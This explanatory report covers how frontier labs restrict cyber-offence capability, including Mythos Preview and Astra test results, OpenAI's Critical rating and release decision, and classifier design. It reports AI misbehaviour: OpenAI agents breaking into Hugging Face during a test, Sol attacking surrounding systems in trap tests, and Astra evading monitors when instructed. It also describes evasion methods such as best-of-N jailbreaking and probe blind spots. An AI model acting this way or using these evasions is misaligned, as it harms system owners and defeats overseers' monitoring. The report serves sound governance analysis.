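# How AI labs restrict dangerous cyber capabilities: filters, tiered access and red lines

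## Which cyber capabilities are the labs trying to restrict?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read and write computer code. The best can now also find security flaws in code and write working attacks that exploit them. The companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, limit who may use these abilities and for what, largely under their own rules. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines a high level of cyber capability as the ability either to attack well-defended systems remotely through flaws their makers don't know about, or to give real help with a complex, stealthy break-in at a company or an industrial site.

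### Vulnerabilities and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner does not intend. OpenBSD, a free operating system with a reputation for tight security, had one for 27 years. In 1998 its developers added a feature to its networking code that let a receiving computer tell the sender which pieces of a transmission had arrived. A subtle mistake in the new code let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it repeatedly by sending it certain malformed data.

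Nobody noticed the flaw in OpenBSD until early 2026, when Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, examine the code. Until then the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no fix because the software's makers don't yet know about it. OpenBSD's maintainers have since patched it. An exploit is the working code or steps that use a vulnerability to attack a system, in this case the data that crashes the machine.

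*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran the search. Anthropic put the program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, picked out places that might contain a flaw, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration if it found something. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that this figure is meaningful only in hindsight, because nobody can tell beforehand which run will succeed.

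Finding a flaw is often easier than exploiting it. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play video. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. Yet Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to build a working attack on that flaw. Modern systems have several layers of protection, and an attacker usually has to chain a few vulnerabilities to get through.

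The jump in 2026 was largest in this second half of the work, turning flaws into exploits. Anthropic had earlier tested its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on a set of already patched flaws in the Firefox browser, and it produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that the ability to go from a flaw to a complete attack chain worried Anthropic more than the ability to find flaws, and was one of the main reasons for holding the model back from general release.

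### Why defenders ask for attacks

Suppose someone sends a model some code and asks it to "find the flaw in this and prove that it is real". The sender may maintain the software. Maintainers get more bug reports than they can handle, and a working exploit helps them decide which bugs to fix first.

Anthropic's staff made almost exactly this request. While searching for bugs in FreeBSD, another free operating system, they asked Mythos Preview to write exploits so that they could sort the bugs by severity and report the worst. After several hours, the model produced a complete exploit for a 17-year-old flaw in the system's file-sharing service, which let anyone on the internet take full control of the server. Carlini and colleagues say they might have dismissed this flaw from reading the code, because a standard protection should have made it unusable. Only the attempt to exploit it showed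 that the protection did not apply there. The defenders had a good reason to ask for an exploit, but an attacker who copied their wording would have received the same one.

Security specialists call a skill of this kind dual use, because it serves both defence and attack. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come before a patch or a break-in. The overlap extends to more aggressive work. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems, and as OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* notes, these testers may need to confirm in a controlled setting that an attack works. They differ from criminals in having the owner's permission and in what they do with the result. The request may not mention either, and a user can lie about both.

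A lab also cannot easily train a capable model without it gaining attacking skills. Anthropic did not specifically train Mythos Preview to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, and say that the same improvements made the model better at patching. To build a model that cannot attack, a lab would probably have to give up much of the programming skill that its customers pay for.

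Although the skill helps both sides, restricting access is meant to give defenders a head start before models like Anthropic's Mythos Preview become common. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage eventually. They cite fuzzers, tools that feed a program masses of random input until it breaks. People feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did to some extent, but they are now a standard part of defence. The risk is greater in the meantime, because a defender has to write a patch and get it onto every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that has missed it. Attackers can also use the patch to find the flaw. In one test, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, the system that runs most of the world's servers. The model selected 40 that looked usable and wrote a successful exploit for more than half of them.

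### What models could do by the end of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also said that engineers with no formal security training had asked for an exploit in the evening and found a finished one the next morning. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) called the accompanying material "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes", and outsiders could check little of it at the time. Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. For some of these, it published cryptographic hashes of its documents so that readers could later confirm it already had them in April.

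Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues also report that after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model had not produced a working attack from outside the machine, because layered defences stopped it. The Linux exploits that did work needed an ordinary user's access to start from.

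Independent evidence comes mostly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, often before their release. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete, from reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a later version of Mythos Preview had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. The later version also finished, in 3 of 10 attempts, a second range that the earlier version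 had failed to complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

Both networks were easy to attack because nobody defended them and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

AISI also uses shorter tasks to track the speed of progress. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the figure for the best models was doubling every 8 months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both scored well above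 that trend. It is hard to measure how far above, because only six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also caps the amount of text that a model may process per task, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do.

Later tests used harder targets. In September 2026 the security company Irregular compared two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra, on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 14% for Sol and 63% for Astra on the challenges Irregular graded Easy, 15% and 30% on Medium ones, and 17% and 39% on Hard ones. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, which suggests that the grades don't closely match how difficult the challenges are for a model. Neither model solved any challenge in the top grade, Elite.

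The most striking result so far dates from 1 December 2026 and comes from Zero Energy, a range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, which contained a weak path for the model to find, it had strong security controls and no deliberate way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every run that they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of completed runs at 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and adds that AISI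 sees the results as support for OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

It is less clear how far this applies to real companies. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intruder. AISI had turned off one important group of Windows defences for technical reasons. It had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the runs measured what the models can do rather than what the public could get from them. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. AISI described this as "a position of assumed compromise"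 (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Zero Energy is therefore good evidence about what happens once an intruder has a foothold, but weak evidence about getting in or staying hidden.

Even so, AISI regards the result as a minimum, since a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve on it. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security, warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. Attackers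 are already using AI. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Such counts depend on what victims notice and choose to report, and this one does not show which models the attackers used.

### Where a lab can enforce a limit

A lab can restrict a model only while it controls the computers that the model runs on. When someone uses Claude or ChatGPT, the model stays on servers that the lab or its cloud provider operates. The user sends a request and receives only the answer. The lab can inspect both, refuse to answer, close the account, or tighten its rules overnight for every user at once.

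A model's capabilities are stored in its weights, the huge set of numbers that training produces. Some developers publish these weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware. The developer of such an open-weight model cannot see the requests made to downloaded copies or take those copies back. If the model was trained to refuse certain requests, a downloaded copy will have the same training, but its new owner can remove the refusals with further training.

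The Zero Energy runs show that restrictions on a hosted model do little to change the underlying model. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network every time. The public version has the same skill behind safeguards, which work only as long as the lab keeps control of the weights. Other developers may also publish a comparable model. Haigh, quoted by Help Net Security, estimates that open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier and expects them to reach Astra's cyber skill during 2027.

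For models they host, the labs combine safety filters, tiered access and red lines. Safety filters automatically stop harmful requests and answers, using both refusals trained into the model and separate systems that check its inputs and outputs. Tiered access gives users different levels of capability depending on who they are and what they have proved. Anthropic, for example, limited Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. Red lines are written rules that name a capability or use and commit the lab to stronger safeguards, a halt or a ban when a model or customer reaches it.

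## How do labs decide that a model has crossed a red line?

A capability threshold is a red line based on what a model can do. Once a model crosses it, the lab must add safeguards, whoever its customers are. A lab can also ban a use for every customer, however capable the model is. OpenAI has used both approaches for political persuasion. Its first safety framework treated persuasion as a dangerous capability to measure, but since 2025 the company has relied on other rules instead, including a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. Labs also set rules for when they must stop their own work, for example by halting a model's development until they know how to protect it.

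A lab enforces a ban on a use by catching the customers who break it, but to apply a capability threshold, it has to find out what a model can do, ideally before an attacker does, and then decide whether that crosses the line. Both steps have proved difficult for cyber skills, as OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 shows in unusual detail.

### From the first frameworks to today's

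In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed similar voluntary commitments. Each promised to set thresholds above which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had published a framework after the summit, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

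OpenAI applied the April 2025 rewrite of its *Preparedness Framework* to Astra. In the rewrite, OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which had played no practical part in its work, and kept "High" and "Critical". It now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable and severe, people could not already cause the same harm with older tools, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to undo. It took these criteria partly from a framework that Meta had published shortly before.

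OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A break-in that cost one company $50 million would fall far below that. The thresholds are for catastrophes, and OpenAI's other safety measures are meant to deal with smaller harms. The company has since added a separate document that, according to OpenAI (2026), explains how its practices fit new Californian and European law.

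### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

For cybersecurity, the 2025 framework sets two levels. "Hardened" targets are systems whose owners have given them strong defences.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove the bottlenecks that limit attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
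| What OpenAI fears | Many more attacks of the kinds that already exist | A catastrophe caused by a single actor, such as the hacking of military or industrial systems |
| Duties before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The same standard, applied to the greater risk |
| Duties during development | Security controls, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development too; a halt until OpenAI has specified what those safeguards must be |
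| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group | The same |

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026.

OpenAI first runs automated tests. For each test, it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. It uses the strongest available settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses, to estimate what a skilled attacker might eventually get the model to do. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

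The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or it can order slower work such as testing by human experts. It also considers how reliable the test was and what the other evidence suggests, so a high score doesn't settle the question automatically.

If the model has crossed a red line, OpenAI writes a second report on how severe harm could still happen and how well each safeguard works. The advisory group then advises whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which a board committee oversees and the board can reverse. But leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without consulting the group.

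When OpenAI wrote the halt rule in April 2025, it had described the safeguards it would expect at the High level but not at the Critical level. The rule therefore required OpenAI to stop at Critical only until it had written its own standard for continuing. OpenAI also said that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

Another clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

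### The line at other labs

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened their definitions to single out the threats it thinks need the strictest governance. It also applies some safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added tracked capability levels in certain domains, which give it more to act on than a single threshold would.

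Anthropic's policy had no formal cyber threshold in 2025. It listed cyber operations as a capability that needed more study and mentioned tiered access as a possible response. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026, one of its main reasons was the model's skill at building complete attack chains, which its researchers had just observed. Outsiders can judge whether that reason was sensible, but they can't easily tell from it how capable the next model would have to be for Anthropic to hold it back too.

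OpenAI's written definition should make its decisions easier to predict. The Astra case shows how much judgement remained even so.

### How Astra came to be rated Critical

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert opinion and a few days of internal tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* points out that this was not yet a Critical rating. But under its framework, OpenAI must start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

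The doubt alone led OpenAI to tighten the protection of Astra's weights, restrict the model's access to networks and tools, and pause internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI also began to monitor every use of Astra in which the model could operate tools.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors its models. Small detectors check a model's internal activity with every piece of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If these systems find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much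 computing power as running the monitored models.

OpenAI then ran further tests to settle the rating. One was ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, and must build an attack. Attacks are scored on 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning setting.

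Astra's perfect score is weaker evidence of its ability to exploit flaws than it seems. A model gets five attempts at each flaw and earns full marks if any one of them ends in full control, so Astra could score 100% even if most of its attempts failed. The flaws were also already public, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model's exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but it recalled a different V8 flaw from 2024 and used that to take control.

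To avoid this problem, OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. On these, Astra gained full control much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also found and used two zero-days, flaws that were still unknown at the time and not part of the test. This is better evidence than the 100% result because Astra could not have memorised any of these flaws.

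Another test in the system card used privately written programs to avoid old flaws. It measured reverse engineering, which is understanding a program without its source code. Attackers often need this skill when they study commercial software. With four tries at each challenge, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol solved 68.7%.

However, all of these tests use prepared targets, while the Critical threshold is about real systems and a model that works alone. OpenAI therefore had its own security experts test Astra on a widely used browser and on the core of an operating system. Astra got the source code, ordinary research tools, a goal and up to 64 subordinate copies of itself. The experts could only supervise for safety and check the results. They could not suggest ideas or steer Astra away from dead ends, as a human researcher working with an AI normally does.

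Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra took up to 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's account into full control of the machine. Both attacks used previously unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI reported them to the software makers but did not name the products, because some systems may still be unpatched.

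Outside testing by Irregular gave a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, while Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-day attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. One of the flaws it exploited let anyone read and change any data in a widely used database system without logging in. But according to the OpenAI system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

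On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) summarises the finding as an ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without step-by-step guidance. However, OpenAI's experts described two hardened targets in detail, while the threshold refers to "many", and Irregular had not seen Astra compromise a fully hardened target. These results don't contradict each other, because the two sets of tests used different targets and conditions. For example, OpenAI gave Astra web access for its expert-led work, while Irregular kept it off the public internet. But the differences show that neither "hardened" nor "many" has a fixed meaning.

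A strict reader could have argued that Astra fell just short of the threshold. OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious rating, and Astra's success in AISI's Zero Energy test that December supports it.

### The decision to release it anyway

OpenAI said in the same announcement that it believed its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm, and it released Astra two days later despite the Critical rating. Customers at first got a restricted version, while a small group of testers had access to the model's most advanced cyber skills. The decision to release depended mainly on whether the safeguards were good enough, and the framework sets no numerical threshold for that.

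OpenAI considered two ways in which Astra might cause a catastrophe. Someone might use it to attack hardened systems, or Astra might attack something without being asked to, as OpenAI's agents had done in July when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test. For deliberate misuse, OpenAI looked at scenarios such as an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions. To prevent such misuse, it relied on trained refusals, which stopped 91.5% of the requests in its jailbreak tests, and on further filters and monitoring.

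The evidence on the second danger was mixed. OpenAI built traps from the hardest tasks in the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. With its usual safeguards off, Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that a lack of failures in such tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested.

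The same card reports that Astra has become harder to monitor. It has more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and puts less incriminating material in it. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without setting them off. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would hide misconduct unprompted. It does mean that monitoring, one of the safeguards behind the decision to release Astra, had become weaker, although OpenAI was using it more widely than before.

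Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI weighed all this correctly. The Safety Advisory Group based its advice, and leadership based its decision, on the full safeguards report. OpenAI keeps that report internal and has released only a summary, because some of the details could help attackers.

### Vague words and worn-out tests

Long before Astra, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High safeguard standard "super vague". It objected that anyone would want to sufficiently minimize the risk at any dangerous level of capability, so the phrase doesn't say what the High level in particular requires. The Astra decision supports this objection. If OpenAI's tests had found that Astra refused 80% of harmful requests, or 99%, an outside reader couldn't tell from the published standard whether it could be released.

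OpenAI could publish a minimum for its safeguards, such as how much effort a skilled tester needs to get a working exploit past them. A lab might aim for that figure rather than for safety, and the figure could become outdated as attackers improve. But readers could at least see when the lab changed it.

A different problem with the capability tests is that they become too easy as models improve. When assessing Astra, OpenAI retired two tests it had used to detect High capability, because the newest models got nearly everything right. Once that happens, a test can no longer distinguish a model just above High from one close to Critical. OpenAI also found that the public grading program for another benchmark did not reliably detect whether a model had exploited the intended flaw. It replaced the grader with one that uses an AI agent to check the work, and reported the improvement to the benchmark's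 maintainer.

These fixes are reasonable, but they mean the lab is choosing and adjusting the tests while using them to judge its own model. Expert-led testing is harder to exhaust, since there will be real browsers to attack for some time, but it is slow, and outsiders can't repeat it while the target's name is secret.

In other areas, OpenAI publishes scores that would suggest a model has crossed a line. For a biology test on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the OpenAI system card sets that score at 36.4%, based on how human experts did. For the cyber tests, it mostly compares Astra with Sol, which shows how much better the newer model is but not how good a model has to be to count as Critical.

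### How outsiders scored the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and their colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and the Canadian company Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

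The low scores partly reflect the standard used. Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural for a young field measured against industries with decades of practice. The study also scored documents, so a company that wrote little but acted carefully would score badly. Since it dates from 2025, it does not cover what the labs changed in 2026.

Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and the thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to keep discretion over important steps, including pausing development. Several measured their own risk against that of their competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could slip across the industry if every lab does this. OpenAI's clause about less careful competitors limits this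 danger by requiring OpenAI to stay more protective than they are, but it still allows OpenAI to lower its standards.

Independent oversight was particularly weak. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail. In other dangerous industries, people in these roles can resist commercial pressure when a product is close to release. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to the labs themselves than to outsiders trying to hold the labs to account.

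The labs have a serious case for flexible wording. They are writing rules for abilities that don't exist yet, with tests that may be out of date by the time those abilities arrive. OpenAI says that its ratings reflect a judgement on all the available evidence, and that its list of possible safeguards is not a checklist. Astra's results support this approach, because a precise rule based on either of two tests could have produced the wrong rating. Astra would have been rated Critical under a rule that made ExploitBench decisive, though old knowledge may have inflated its score. It would have been cleared under a rule that required success on Irregular's hardest challenges, because it solved none of the seven.

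Safeguards present a similar difficulty. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September 2026, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any major run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind aviation and nuclear companies use. But OpenAI treats this as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. When the paper came out, four weeks after OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, the company was still working on a framework to set out these practices.

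This argument is good support for flexible tests, but weaker support for letting the lab judge the results alone. A lab can say in advance who outside the company will examine the evidence, even if it leaves open which evidence will matter. The SaferAI scores support this, since the largest gap was in governance, where the typical framework scored 20% and the best existing practice scored 75%. Labs have the least need to wait for new science in governance, because other industries developed audits and separate risk officers long ago.

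OpenAI has added more checks to the process since the summer. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. The wording is still loose, because it only provides that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

In November 2026, under political pressure after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will look for models that might secretly work against their developers, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training. This could reveal whether some of the safeguards work, but none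 of the listed tasks includes deciding whether a model has crossed the cyber threshold.

A month later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that the industry share its thresholds. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, so that labs would not lose ground by being careful. The proposal concerns AI more capable than humans in general. It would measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text and which OpenAI describes as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. A common scale would make it harder for a lab to change its own threshold unnoticed. But it would not measure whether a model can break into a hardened browser, so labs would still need cyber tests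 and someone to judge the results.

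## How do filters decide which cyber requests to block?

Suppose a programmer gives a chatbot the source code of a small file server, asks it to find the flaw that keeps crashing the server, and then asks for a working exploit. OpenAI and Anthropic pass such a request through several safeguards, which use the text, the model's internal activity as it processes the text, and the account's history.

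Anthropic has described its filters in most detail for Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but much stricter safeguards. Only vetted partners can use Mythos 5.

### From the request to the answer

The model itself may refuse. During training, developers give it dangerous requests and reward it for declining them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives stealing credentials as an example of what the company trains its models to refuse. Because the model works with the whole conversation, it can help with the crash and still decline to write the exploit. But it cannot check what the user says about anything outside the conversation, and a persistent user can keep trying new arguments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the September successors to Fable 5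 and Mythos 5, reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent model.

Labs therefore add classifiers, separate AI systems that look for harmful content and can stop the model from answering. Anthropic builds each of its classifiers from a version of Claude prompted or further trained to detect one kind of violation, and it can run several at once alongside a conversation. An input classifier can block the programmer's request before the model responds. An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, which helps when an innocent-looking question about a crash leads to attack code. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks also cover files, web results and anything else the model reads. Text the user never typed, such as attack notes stored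 next to the server's code, can therefore trigger a block.

Running a large classifier on every message takes a lot of computing power. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, founder Katie Moussouris recalls that Anthropic's own researchers found an early design impractical, partly for this reason and partly because it refused too many harmless queries.

Fable 5.1 therefore uses two stages, much as OpenAI does when it monitors its own models. A small detector called a probe detects patterns in the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a larger classifier. The system then combines the outputs of both to decide whether to block. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that work on activations.

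A probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model already produces. It may also catch a harmful request in unusual wording, provided the activations still reflect what the user wants. However, if the probe misses a harmful conversation, the larger classifier never checks it.

How well both detectors work depends on their training examples. For its cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected prohibited exchanges and added versions that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most, including attacks written by its automated red-teaming systems. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools on its own, because widespread abuse would depend on them. An attack that resembles none of these examples is more likely to get through.

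### What a lab can learn from an account's history

OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts it considers higher risk. Its models refuse a broader range of cyber requests from these accounts, and its monitoring uses more context about them. The programmer with the crashing server might therefore get different answers depending on the account used. OpenAI's announcement gives no criteria for the risk rating. The approach also does little against someone who has taken over a trusted account. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Anthropic says credentials stolen from its business customers played a part in some misuse.

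Labs can detect some attacks only by comparing many requests. An attacker can split a job into harmless-looking parts and ask for each in a separate conversation. In best-of-N jailbreaking, the attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a request in the hope that one works. If a filter missed 1% of harmful requests at random, an attacker who sent 100 versions would have a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. A reviewer who saw all 100 together would easily recognise the attempt.

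To make such comparisons, the lab has to keep the conversations. Anthropic had agreed not to store some business customers' data. When it released Fable 5, it began keeping these customers' prompts and answers for 30 days, as Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains. It already stored consumers' conversations, so nothing changed for them. By default, no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as after an automated system flags it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. It can keep flagged conversations for up to two years, according to CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*.

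Many banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not use the model on these terms, and Microsoft restricted its use internally. In September, Anthropic announced a system that will keep the data in cloud storage controlled by the customer. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced its own way of monitoring without retaining prompts. Willing reports that until Anthropic's system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no retention. Anthropic can still block single requests from these customers, but it presumably loses much of its ability to spot patterns across requests. Anthropic is less flexible with security professionals who want looser filters. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires most of them to accept retention.

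When Anthropic suspects a violation, it can warn the user, slow down or limit the account, or close it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* adds that a block does not by itself mean the user broke the rules. The company deliberately blocks many requests that it believes are honest.

### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
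|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, hiding malware from antivirus software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
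| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, patching, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The categories depend on how much a skill helps attackers compared with defenders. Defenders use some of the prohibited techniques too, for example to test whether disguised malware would get past their antivirus software. Anthropic blocks these techniques anyway because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar approach, partly because attackers can disguise their intent. It considers how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how much damage could follow, how much the answer would help defenders, how often legitimate users make the request, and how technically complex the request is.

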